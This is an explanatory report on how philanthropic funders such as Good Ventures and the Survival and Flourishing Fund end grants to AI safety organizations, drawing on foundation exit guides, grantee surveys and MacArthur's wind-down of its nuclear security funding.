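# How philanthropic funders end support for AI safety organizations

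## Who pays for AI safety work, and what it means for a funder to leave

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. AI companies and a few governments do part of this work in-house. Nonprofits, small institutes and university groups do much of the rest. They have little to sell, so they depend on grants, and most of the grant money comes from a handful of wealthy donors. An exit is a funder's decision to stop supporting an organization, or a kind of work, that it has funded before. Because there are so few funders, one exit can cost a group more than half of its income.

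### The funders

The biggest donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune began with Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the foundation held about $10 billion in late 2025, Moskovitz personally had another $11 billion, and the couple had given away more than $4 billion, the largest share to global health.

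Good Ventures relies on a separate organization, Coefficient Giving, to find and vet grants. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the foundation and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that its staff stayed separate from the foundation because they wanted to advise other donors once they had the capacity. Across all causes, they directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

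The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. For each round it assembles a panel of evaluators, called Recommenders. Each Recommender states how valuable the next dollar would be at each applicant, and an algorithm then has them take turns assigning some of the money according to those values. The fund had six Recommenders in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023) and twelve in the round covered by its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. An unofficial tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, puts that round at $34 million for 89 organizations, with 86 percent going to AI. The fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Because the panel can change between rounds, a group may win money one year and none the next without any Recommender having lowered their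 opinion of it.

The Long-Term Future Fund was one of the smaller funders, making small grants to individuals and new projects. It was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Between 2017 and 2026 the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder new to the same causes in 2022, ended that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

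### Recommending a grant and paying for it

Open Philanthropy wrote on its public grant pages that it had "recommended" a grant, which is accurate because Good Ventures or another donor supplies the money. Before that, a program officer investigates a group and proposes an amount, and colleagues approve it. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) states that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Similarly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel recommends grants that Tallinn pays for.

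People in the field mostly say that Open Philanthropy "funded" a group, even when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant and Good Ventures paid for it. This shorthand is harmless as long as Good Ventures accepts every recommendation. But in 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several lines of work, and said the decision "was made by Good Ventures and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy". A grantee could therefore lose its funding even if the staff who had studied its work still wanted to support it.

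The gap was still there in October 2025. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the advisers sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It also claims they can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit donors, and nobody outside it can check this estimate. If it is even roughly right, though, Good Ventures declines some grants that are better than some it funds, so its refusal is weak evidence about a group's quality.

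The distinction matters to the grantee. A group that loses the payer but keeps the adviser's good opinion may get introductions to other donors. If it loses the adviser's support, it probably won't get those introductions, and it also loses a recommendation that other donors are likely to ask for.

### How concentrated the money is

The best first-hand figures come from Coefficient Giving, which reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

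It is harder to work out what share of the field this represents. In October 2025 the advisers called themselves and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy but gave no percentage. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven funders, with $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit. Coefficient's share of the listed total is a little under three-quarters, or about 70 percent using Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

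A rougher estimate gives Coefficient Giving a smaller share. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient's own $168 million that year would be 22 to 37 percent of that total. The $168 million apparently leaves out grants for policy work, and the bulletin's table surely misses some donors, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The three-quarters figure is best read as Coefficient's share of the money from funders that an applicant could name.

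That share is likely to fall even as the dollars rise. The bulletin's expected figures for 2026 are $350 million from Longview and $250 million, up from nothing in 2025, from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company OpenAI. Those amounts would reduce Coefficient's share to about 56 percent. The OpenAI figure is uncertain because the foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, reported in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), covers life sciences, jobs and community programs as well as AI.

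For an organization that fears losing a funder, that funder's share of the whole field matters less than whether another could replace it. Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, treats this as the real test of concentration and writes that often no other funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs a donor advisory and discloses a conflict of interest, but his claim that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder fits the bulletin's figures for 2025, in which only Longview gave more than a tenth of Coefficient's total. A funder with $35 million a year for 89 organizations can't take over a $5 million grant without dropping many others.

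Grantees know this, and Coefficient Giving reported that many of the strongest want only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it take another from Good Ventures, and each dollar it loses elsewhere means it must also give up one from Good Ventures. Diversifying is also slow. In 2026, a Coefficient grantmaker answering a question under the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said one reason good organizations had funding gaps was that they were looking for other donors, and other money was scarcer than Coefficient's.

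The grants keep getting larger. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. That is more than double what Epoch had received over the previous four years, and the group is roughly tripling its capacity. Ending a grant of that size would cut off funding for a much larger payroll.

### The forms an exit takes, and the reasons for it

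The simplest form of exit is non-renewal, in which a grant runs out and no new one follows, with or without an announcement. From outside, it looks just like a delay. The same Coefficient grantmaker mentioned groups whose renewals were waiting because no one had time to investigate them. The director of such a group can't tell for some months whether the funder has left.

An exit grant is a last grant, labelled as such, meant to give the grantee time to find other money. Many foundations call it a tie-off grant. In a taper, the funder makes a series of shrinking payments over a stated period. In a handover, another grantmaker takes over the funder's grantees. In a sudden stop, the money ends at once, with no final grant and sometimes before all promised payments have been made.

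Real exits combine these. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it, they planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining balance on existing applications and similar projects and to give about $0.9 million to the successor fund as a seed grant. They also passed live applications to Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round, if the applicant agreed, but with no promise that any would be funded.

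Funders leave for performance-based or strategy-based reasons. A performance-based reason is that the grantee's work or management fell short of what the funder expected. A strategy-based reason is that the funder's own priorities, capacity or tolerance for a kind of work changed, regardless of the grantee's quality. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave strategy-based reasons that did not reflect on any grantee. Other grantmakers had moved into the field, the managers had other projects they thought more valuable, and unusual grants had caused legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund.

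Open Philanthropy briefly stated a reason of this kind when it ended support for Future of Research, a group outside AI safety that works to improve how science operates as a profession. The group received a two-year, $300,000 grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2016. Open Philanthropy later recommended a $150,000 "exit grant" to support the group while it looked for other funders. This equaled one more year of funding at the earlier rate and was general support, which a grantee may spend on anything within its mission. The staff explained that they had given less attention to science policy than they had anticipated and did not feel they were "in a position to properly evaluate" the group's work.

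In that explanation, Open Philanthropy neither praised nor criticized the work, so a prospective donor who read the page would learn only that the previous funder had stopped looking at the work. Good Ventures went further in 2024, when it wrote that its decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work. Future of Research's staff did at least review the page before it was published, which gave them a chance to object to the account of their exit.

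Many grants will end partly because of the funder's plans and partly because of how the group's work compares with that of others. Coefficient, for example, expects to keep turning down good proposals to pay for its most important bets, so a group that cleared the bar two years ago may miss a higher one today. Hits-based giving, which means funding many projects likely to fail for the sake of a few large successes, makes these reasons harder to separate, because the funder expected most of the projects to disappoint.

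### What final money buys

Runway is how long an organization can operate on its reserves and committed income. A hypothetical organization spends $4 million a year and has $2 million in reserve. One funder supplies $2.4 million (60 percent) of the annual budget, and other donors supply the remaining $1.6 million. The large funder then leaves. This example assumes that the other donors keep giving, nobody replaces the lost money, the director cuts nothing, and any final funding arrives in equal monthly payments.

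If the funding stops suddenly, the organization is short $2.4 million a year, or $200,000 a month, so its $2 million reserve lasts 10 months. A one-year exit grant of the full $2.4 million covers the shortfall for 12 months before the organization has to draw on its reserve, which extends the runway to 22 months.

Under a three-year taper at 75, 50 and 25 percent of the old grant, the funder pays $1.8 million in the first year. The organization is short by $600,000, and its reserve falls to $1.4 million. In the second year the funder pays $1.2 million, the shortfall is also $1.2 million, and the reserve falls to $200,000. In the third year the funder pays $600,000, which leaves a shortfall of $1.8 million, or $150,000 a month. The remaining $200,000 covers about six weeks, so the organization runs out of cash a little over 25 months after the taper begins.

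| Final money | Total promised | Months until the reserve is gone | Months until it falls to $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sudden stop) | $0 | 10 | 5 |
| One-year exit grant | $2.4M | 22 | 17 |
| Three-year taper | $3.6M | 25 | 16 |
| The taper's total, paid on the first day | $3.6M | 28 | 23 |

With the taper, the funder commits $1.2 million more than with the exit grant, and the organization can run for about three months longer. The same $3.6 million would last until month 28 if the funder paid it all on the first day. The taper falls short of that because its last $530,000 or so is due after the organization has run out of cash. The funder could also extend the runway to 28 months, at no extra cost, by paying each year's amount in January.

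The last column is probably closer to how a board would think, because an organization that closes owes its staff notice pay and has to end its leases. If the director won't let the reserve fall below $1 million, or three months' spending, the money lasts 16 months with the taper and 17 with the exit grant. The taper is the larger promise, but it gives the director one month less to find a new funder.

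Tapers make more sense for an organization that intends to shrink. If the director cuts the budget by $600,000 each year to match the falling payments, the organization never draws on its reserve, and after the third year it continues on $1.6 million a year with its other donors. The one-year exit grant could fund the same gradual cuts if the funder lets the grantee carry unspent money into later years, but the grantee would also have to draw $1.2 million from its reserve.

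The least certain assumption is that the other donors will keep giving. Some of them may have given to match the big funder, or because it had vetted the group. If they withdraw a quarter of their money too, the shortfall after a sudden stop rises to $2.8 million a year, and the group runs out of money in eight and a half months instead of ten.

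## What foundations have learned about ending grants responsibly

Foundations in other fields have been ending grants for much longer than AI safety funders have, and since 2007 several have published advice on how to do it. They often call the goal a "responsible exit", which roughly means that the funder warns the grantee early, gives the real reason, provides enough final funding for the grantee to adjust, and helps it look for support elsewhere. The guides mostly agree, but nearly all of their advice comes from asking people about exits they had been through. Hardly anyone has checked later which grantees survived and whether the funder's conduct affected their survival.

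### The guides and where their advice comes from

The earliest of these is GrantCraft's *The Effective Exit* (2007), a guide by Anne Mackinnon and Jan Jaffe in a series that collects the experience of working grantmakers. Its contributors advise funders to treat exits as normal and to raise the subject when the relationship begins. The guide includes a checklist that New York Foundation staff used with grantees as an exit approached. For a group with one dominant funder, the most useful item is probably whether the foundation's grant makes up a shrinking share of the group's budget.

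In 2011 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, paid for *Exiting Responsibly*, a study of foundations that leave a whole field. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Kibbe, 2017) calls the study rigorous and quotes its criticism that foundations commonly leave "with little advance notice and unclear rationales", as well as its argument that careful planning can preserve what earlier grants achieved.

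Russell Kerkhoven and Rosien Herweijer wrote the follow-up to the first guide, GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013). They drew on interviews with many practitioners, mainly in Europe and the United States, as well as on existing literature, blog comments and a webinar. According to Candid's notice for *Foundations Moving On*, none of the participants in a GrantCraft webinar thought the exit they had been involved in was well planned or executed. (Candid is the nonprofit that now publishes the GrantCraft material.)

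The most specific advice comes from *210 Goodbyes* (Norris, 2018), an essay for the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, which was spending all its money and closing. Ruth Norris, a consultant, had worked on about 210 final grants, which she counted by listing the organizations from memory with colleagues. She also used grantee reports and conversations with grantees and other funders. She writes that the outcome of an exit depends less on how much money the grantee loses than on how carefully both sides prepare. That conclusion would be convenient for funders, but she gives no data for it.

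The newest guide is *When Shift Happens*, by Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025), who are staff at three foundations. They drew on literature, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and nonprofit leaders, and their own careers. In 2026, Teleki told Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, that earlier frameworks had mostly described the funder's side, with conclusions like "we exited well, our reputation is intact". The new framework's seven principles cover the whole relationship, from the funder's arrival to what it publishes after leaving.

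These works overlap a good deal. GrantCraft's second guide builds on its first. Kibbe worked for the Bechtel Foundation, which also published Norris's essay and commissioned the main survey of exits, so much of the evidence is connected to a single closing foundation. The guides agree partly because the same people have been talking to each other, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

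### Notice and final money

Norris wants funders to start discussing the end of a grant at least one year ahead, and preferably two. *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?*, Bell, Teleki and Vazquez's (2026) summary of their article, recommends reducing funding gradually over at least a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, a guide for its own staff, also allows about a year when stopping would do no catastrophic damage. One funder Kibbe interviewed thought the right period depended on the relationship. In this funder's view, a warning four months into the second year could be enough for a two-year project, but a large, long-running grant needed more.

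A funder's warning that it will leave may not help if it gives no date. A practitioner told GrantCraft about an international donor that kept saying it would be in the country only for a short time, never said when it would leave, and then took everyone by surprise. Norris advises funders to state in the grant agreement that a grant is the last, because the fundraiser who heard the news in a meeting may have left by the time the money runs out. She finds that even then, a good proportion of grantees keep asking about new proposals.

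Advice on final funding varies. In the practice Norris describes, the funder provides about 18 months of funding at the old grant's rate as general support, usually all at once when the agreement is signed. The hypothetical organization in the previous section would receive $3.6 million on the first day, the same total as under the three-year taper, but with three more months of runway. Kibbe's interviewees instead recommended reducing support over several years where possible, to spare grantees a "fiscal cliff".

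The Skillman Foundation, a Detroit funder where Bell works, tapered its grants over three years and gave more to small and grassroots groups, which its staff expected the exit to hurt most. It also paid separately for planning, fundraising and other organizational needs, because nonprofits often spend flexible money on the people they serve and leave their own needs unmet. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation of how its grantees experienced the exit, which few funders in this literature have done.

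In Candid's summary, *The Effective Exit* gives exit grants a narrower purpose, which is to pay for reviewing the work and sharing its lessons. Such a grant could help a grantee make its case to other donors, but it doesn't cover salaries for long. A funder can therefore truthfully say it gave an exit grant even if the money would never have kept the grantee running much longer.

### Finding other funders, and giving a reason

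All the guides tell funders to help grantees find replacement money. One grantmaker in *Foundations Moving On* says a program officer is in a way a "shadow" development officer for the grantee and needs to know who else might pay for the work later. Norris cautions about fairness, since a funder that introduces some grantees to donors will have to explain its choice to the rest.

The most common mistake seems to be paying for fundraising help at the end of a grant. Norris says final grants for new fundraising staff fail fairly often, because those staff can take three to five years to bring in more than they cost. Kibbe heard the same from funders. One had hired fundraising consultants for a group of organizations, most of which the foundation had created, and didn't think any of the organizations had benefited much. Another had better results from bringing new donors to the work directly.

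Introducing grantees to other funders only helps if there are other funders willing to consider them. One funder told Kibbe that its central place in its field had made it harder to attract others, because they saw it as already so involved. Something similar may happen in AI safety, where one funder supplies so much of the money. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Funding's Not Forever, But Foundations Must Help Grantees Manage Transitions* describes how several of the foundation's last grants required grantees to raise matching money. A matching requirement gives other donors a reason to give by a deadline, but if there are few other donors, the grantee could fail to raise the match and lose the grant as well.

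A written account of the work can also help grantees find new funders. One foundation executive told GrantCraft that she had commissioned an external evaluation after deciding to leave certain fields, and that the former grantees used the results to market themselves. A grantee quoted in Candid's *What Grantees Wish Grantmakers Knew about Exiting* wanted the former funder to post a report on its website for new donors to read. Such a report costs the funder very little and explains why it left, which is what a new donor is most likely to ask.

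Funders often avoid saying why they are ending a grant. Bell told Grantmakers In Health that when funders don't explain an exit, other people make up their own stories about it, which may be wrong about both the decision and the quality of the work. *Foundations Moving On* describes a European foundation that gave a full explanation. It supported women's funds around the world and decided not to renew two weak ones. Six months before their grants ended, it sent them eight pages of feedback against stated criteria. Both funds were very upset. One fund's board fixed many of the problems, and the foundation renewed its support. The other fund ran its own very successful fundraising campaign.

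The same foundation gave a strong grantee 24 months' notice and spent much of that time discussing what would replace its money. No replacement funder looked feasible, so the grantee began to earn income by training other groups. The weak grantee, which had only six months' notice, apparently did find donors. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that blunt criticism can sometimes be more useful than a kind exit, because the grantee can act on it.

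Candid's *Communicating Clearly With Grantees*, taken from the 2007 guide, warns program staff against phrases like "If it were up to me", because a grantee who hears that staff disagreed with the decision will naturally try to get someone else at the foundation to reverse it. This is good advice for an ordinary foundation, but it fits less well at Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, where a grantee has good reason to want to know that the adviser still thought well of its work.

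### What the surveys and interviews found

*Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019), commissioned by the Bechtel Foundation, is the main attempt to survey both foundations and nonprofits. In 2018, Behrens and Gordillo, who worked at the Johnson Center for Philanthropy at a university in Michigan, emailed 407 members of Independent Sector, an American association of foundations and nonprofits. Seventeen of the 134 foundations and 26 of the 273 nonprofits completed the survey. The researchers then interviewed staff at four of the foundations and two of the nonprofits. Most of the figures below come from 14 or 15 foundations and 18 nonprofits, so 6 percent of nonprofits is one organization.

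| Question | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Did the exit include help to build the grantee's capacity? | 64% yes | 6% yes |
| How much notice did the foundation give? (most common answer) | Two to three years | One year or less |
| Did the grant agreement mention the exit? | 53% yes | 6% yes |
| Did grantees help to shape the exit plan? | Nearly 90% yes, among those with a plan | None |
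| Did grantees depend on the foundation? | 71% agreed | 33% agreed |
| Was the foundation open about the exit process? | Under half agreed | Nearly three-quarters agreed |

The survey can't establish whether foundations are flattering themselves in these answers. Behrens and Gordillo could not match the nonprofits with the foundations that had left them, so the two columns describe different exits. They also suspect that foundations with careful exit plans and nonprofits with a grievance were more willing to give interviews. If the same was true of the survey, the gaps could appear even if everyone answered accurately. Also, on openness, the nonprofits' answers were more favorable than the foundations' own.

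The foundations also set a low standard for success. All of them said their exit plan had prepared them to leave, but many cited only the plan's existence as evidence. Nearly 80 percent of the nonprofits said the exit had hurt their work, although most had not considered themselves dependent on the foundation.

The two interviewed nonprofits are a small test of Norris's claim that care matters more than money. Both got less than three months' notice. One said the loss had done it no harm. The other had received its grant for eight or nine years and relied on it for a large part of its budget. Its director had to change staff and programs and start emergency fundraising, and the person interviewed thought the harm had probably outweighed the grant's value. Since both got equally poor notice, the obvious difference was how much of the budget the funder supplied. Two cases can't settle the question,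 but they count against her claim. So does the fact that an organization runs out of money sooner when it loses a larger share of its budget, other things being equal.

Behrens and Gordillo's best-known finding is that general support is hard to replace. Six foundations said they had made a final grant of general support or other flexible funding, and only four nonprofits had received one. People at both foundations and nonprofits said no other money was as hard to find, which is plausible, since many donors prefer to pay for a project they can describe. Restricting the final grant would leave the same hole in the budget and give the director less freedom to deal with it. Behrens and Gordillo suggest adding help with organizational capacity, but Kibbe and Norris both found that such help often comes too late if the funder waits until the exit to provide it.

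Behrens and Gordillo report that nonprofits, rating foundations for fair treatment on a seven-point scale, gave an average of 6.7 to those that were closing, 4.4 to those that had changed strategy and 3.3 to those that left for other reasons. Grantees probably do resent an exit less when it is clearly not about them. But the 6.7 comes from three nonprofits and the 3.3 from four, and Behrens and Gordillo don't say how many of the "other reasons" were criticisms of the grantee.

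Kibbe's 2017 study in *The Foundation Review*, a journal about philanthropy, has more detail but no percentages. She interviewed 19 people about more than a dozen exits, promised them confidentiality, and asked each to suggest others to talk to. Nearly all of them recommended planning for the exit from the start, though virtually none of the funders had done so.

In the worst cases Kibbe studied, people within the foundation disagreed about what it had promised. At one foundation, staff believed they had promised ten years of support, but the board thought it had promised five and declined to renew. An executive there told Kibbe that only two of the ten grantees had been able to continue the work as planned. This is about as close as her study comes to outcome data, and it is one person's account. There is also no way to know how many of the ten would have continued as planned after a full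 decade of support. Only one of the funders she studied had commissioned an evaluation after leaving, and it did not share the report outside the foundation.

Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues describe *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (2023) as the first empirical study of exits in ocean conservation funding. They interviewed 47 people, mostly program officers, with experience at 36 foundations, then discussed the preliminary findings with 41 people at an online workshop. The workshop was a weak check on the results because 32 of the 41 had also been interviewed. The sample included ten of the twenty largest marine funders, so it was good for learning how funders think, but it can't show what happened to grantees.

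Le Cornu and colleagues sort exits by cause. They call an exit embedded if the funder planned it from the start, organic if it resulted from something that happened during the funding relationship, and forced if events outside the foundation's control caused it, such as a financial crash. Some program officers with time-limited grants didn't think they had any exits to discuss, which suggests that they may not have talked much with their grantees about the end of funding. Organic exits include both those where a board changes its priorities and those where a grantee's work disappoints, and both the grantee and its next donor would want to know which happened.

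### The case for a long goodbye, and the case against

The best argument for ending grants gradually is that organizations can't adjust quickly. Donors take time to decide, directors have to plan around leases and staff, and a new fundraiser may take years to bring in more than they cost. In one of Kibbe's cases, the foundation's staff learned of the board's decision about three weeks before a conference with all the grantees, where they had to announce that there would be no more money. Abrupt exits can also waste what the funder has already spent. At another foundation, a new chief executive wanted to move money to new projects, but the leadership concluded from an outside evaluation that stopping after five years would undo a lot of progress, and they kept a smaller version of the existing program going.

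Extended final support also uses money that could go to something else. Kibbe notes that funders set aside or delayed other opportunities while they paid for work they no longer ranked first. One foundation required every unit to cut its budget by 25 percent to create a fund for final grants. A funder that left a portfolio of $10 million a year and gave every grantee 18 months of final support would commit $15 million to work it had decided to leave. If the same money would do twice as much good in its new area, the funder would give up as much good as $7.5 million would do there, minus the value of whatever the final grants preserve. A funder that cares a lot about cost-effectiveness has to take that loss seriously, and so should anyone judging its conduct.

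Some organizations ought to close, or at least shrink, and generous final funding may delay that. One funder admitted to Kibbe that it had "a long, poor track record" of continuing to fund groups when it shouldn't have, especially those it had helped to start. A former regional director told GrantCraft that funders may overvalue keeping organizations alive, since people carry what they learned into other jobs. Another grantmaker had seen grantees put their effort into seeking exceptions and extensions to a last contract instead of their main work.

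Bell and colleagues leave open when a funder should tell a grantee about ending support. Telling the grantee too early may cause needless stress, and may lead good staff to look for other jobs before the director has found new money. The grantee has less chance to plan if the funder waits.

Still, most arguments for a slow exit are about giving the grantee time to adjust, while most objections are about the money it requires. Early notice costs a funder little once it has decided to leave. Long notice followed by a single payment of general support would therefore provide much of the benefit without years of further grants. This looks better than a taper of the same total value, unless the grantee plans to shrink in steps. A taper does protect the funder's money if the grantee closes halfway through, but it doesn't help the grantee in that case.

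No one has properly tested these lessons. Kibbe did not compare grantees whose funding was tapered with similar ones whose funding stopped suddenly. Neither did Behrens and Gordillo, who reviewed the earlier literature and found little research on whether any exit tactic works. Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health that people in the field rarely go back to measure the medium- and long-term effects. He also relayed a grantee's remark that the exit by the Omidyar Network, where he had worked, ranked in the top quarter of those the grantee had been through. The grantee called its final funding very generous, but it was speaking to someone it knew as an employee of the funder.

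Simply comparing grantees' survival rates would be misleading, because funders choose which grantees get a careful exit. If they give tapers to the grantees they admire, tapers will look more effective than they are. If they give more to the groups they expect to suffer most, as Skillman did, generous exits will look less effective than they are. A foundation that leaves a whole field at once could partly avoid this problem, because some grantees will have just renewed their grants when it decides to leave, while others will have grants about to expire. The amount of notice they get would depend mostly on when their grants happened to end, and someone could check on both groups three years later.

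## MacArthur's exit from nuclear security: a large bet ended in public

Nuclear security is probably the closest precedent for how losing a large funder would affect AI safety. In both fields, a small number of nonprofits work to prevent a catastrophe, and a few foundations supply much of their money. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a large funder based in Chicago, told its nuclear grantees that it was winding down a program with roots in the 1980s. It kept funding them for almost three more years. Its exit is unusually well documented because it published the evaluation behind its decision and commissioned a second one on the final grants.

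### MacArthur's procedure for ending a program

The MacArthur Foundation's staff guide, *Ending*, gives four examples of reasons a strategy might end: its planned period is over, outside events have ruined its chances, it has met its goals early, or poor results call for a change. Staff then choose one of three ways to wind down, only one of which MacArthur calls an "exit".

| MacArthur's term | When staff use it | Time allowed |
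|---|---|---|
| End | Stopping would not cause catastrophic disruption, or the grants were part of a short-term effort anyway | About a year's notice |
| Exit | The time and money set aside are used up, the goals are met, or the work is not going as expected | Two to three years |
| Legacy | The foundation wants to secure what the work achieved, pass on its lessons, or manage the risks of leaving | Two to five years |

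The guide sets a notice period only for a simple end. The other periods cover the wind-down, so a grantee could have less warning than the table suggests if staff spend the first months planning. During an exit or legacy phase, the foundation may also pay for a "capstone", a final project with a fixed end date.

Before MacArthur leaves a field, its staff write a paper that explains the decision and lists all current grants. They flag general support, grants to anchor institutions, and grants that go back ten years or more. They also describe the risks to grantees, to the field and to MacArthur's own reputation. The flags are a reasonable guide to which grantees will suffer most, but staff aren't asked for the most direct measure, how much of each grantee's budget comes from MacArthur.

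Julia Stasch, who became MacArthur's president in 2014, had staff develop principles like these when she closed programs in housing, juvenile justice, conservation and reproductive health. She described them to the philanthropy news site Inside Philanthropy. Staff sorted grantees by the type and duration of their support. Groups with early-stage work or a grant for one specific proposal could simply reach the end of their funding. Groups with longer relationships to MacArthur were to get tie-off grants over several years, the length and amount to be worked out in close consultation with them. Closing a long-standing initiative could take three or four years, and MacArthur might spend more on it in that time than before.

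Stasch also wanted to avoid the impression that MacArthur was judging its grantees, so the foundation stressed that it was only choosing where to put its money. Grantees and other donors can believe that more easily when a foundation closes a whole program than when it drops one group and renews a similar one. Stasch was describing her own reform, however, and the article doesn't quote any grantee who went through it.

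### The bet and its evaluation

MacArthur started its peace and security program in 1984. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page, it spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades. Around 2015 it began closing the wider program but kept the nuclear work, as Inside Philanthropy's *Scary Stakes* reported at the time. The nuclear work became one of MacArthur's "Big Bets", large programs with a time limit and an ambitious goal. The goal was an international agreement by 2030 to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. By 2025, MacArthur hoped to see a more stable "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and norms that restrain nuclear weapons.

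Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations, an average of nearly $18 million a year. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) uses a lower average of $15 million, about a third of the roughly $47 million a year from all private donors. The higher average would make MacArthur's share slightly larger. Toma's figures come from the database of an association of peace and security funders that she led at the time.

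ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur had hired in 2017, carried out the evaluation. *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that grantees had produced credible policy proposals, kept diplomatic channels open, and contributed to several national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium reprocessing facility in South Carolina and American funding for research on whether naval submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons. But the report found no clear path from these results to the goals for 2025 and 2030, and concluded that the nuclear regime was considerably weaker than when the program began. The United States had withdrawn from several agreements, and talks on a treaty to stop producing weapons material had stalled.

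They were less sure why the program had fallen short. The political environment was difficult, but their data might also have missed some effects, or the reasoning linking the grants to the goals might have had gaps. MacArthur had also adapted very little. In 2017, with the Trump administration in office, its board approved more spending to protect the nuclear regime, but the foundation did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes.

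Gienapp and colleagues evaluated a strategy, and the MacArthur Foundation says in its own summary that they did not set out to assess grantees' work in general or the wider nuclear field. The foundation calls any broader use of the findings "a misuse of this report", a statement that a grantee could show to a prospective donor.

### The decision and the stated reason

The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grantmaking, after planning a final $30 million, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, publicly explained the decision in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, writing that they saw no "line of sight to achieving our strategy's ambitious goals within the Big Bet's timeframe".

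This is a criticism of the strategy, or at least its deadline, rather than the grantees. Valerie Chang, who headed the program, told Inside Philanthropy that the grantees had had "a deep and critical impact" (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). She also attributed part of the problem to the political landscape. MacArthur's reason for leaving was therefore about strategy, although disappointing results had prompted it.

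The stated reason explains why MacArthur ended this bet, but not why it left the field. Gienapp and colleagues had listed opportunities for further work, including alternatives to the theory of nuclear deterrence, so MacArthur could have set a more modest goal or allowed more time. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, came closer to explaining the exit in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. He said the foundation had to end programs to change with the times and support a more diverse set of grantees. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear program for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares Fund, a smaller nuclear grantmaker. The program may have been easier to close under a new president and without its most experienced advocate, but Chang and colleagues mention neither change.

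MacArthur's later account makes the ending sound more routine than it was. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* begins its explanation by noting that Big Bets are "time-limited by design". They are, but according to a footnote in the second evaluation, the nuclear program ended earlier than planned. John Tierney, director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a grantee, told Inside Philanthropy that he had not expected the decision and wasn't sure anyone he knew in the field had.

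Accounts differ on when MacArthur announced its withdrawal. The foundation emailed its grantees in February 2021. It later wrote, in *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*, that it had announced then that it would "shift away" from the strategy and carry out a capstone project, which a reader could take to mean a change of direction within the field. Toma dates the announcement of the withdrawal to June 2021. MacArthur's staff later concluded that a funder should start with a concrete plan for ending its support and that it should avoid ambiguity when communicating.

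### What the final $30 million paid for

The capstone ran from 2021 to 2023 and averaged $10 million a year, at least a third less than MacArthur had given before. MacArthur then ended the funding entirely. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* lists the last 14 grants, worth over $6 million, which followed 28 earlier ones. The last projects were due to finish in 2024.

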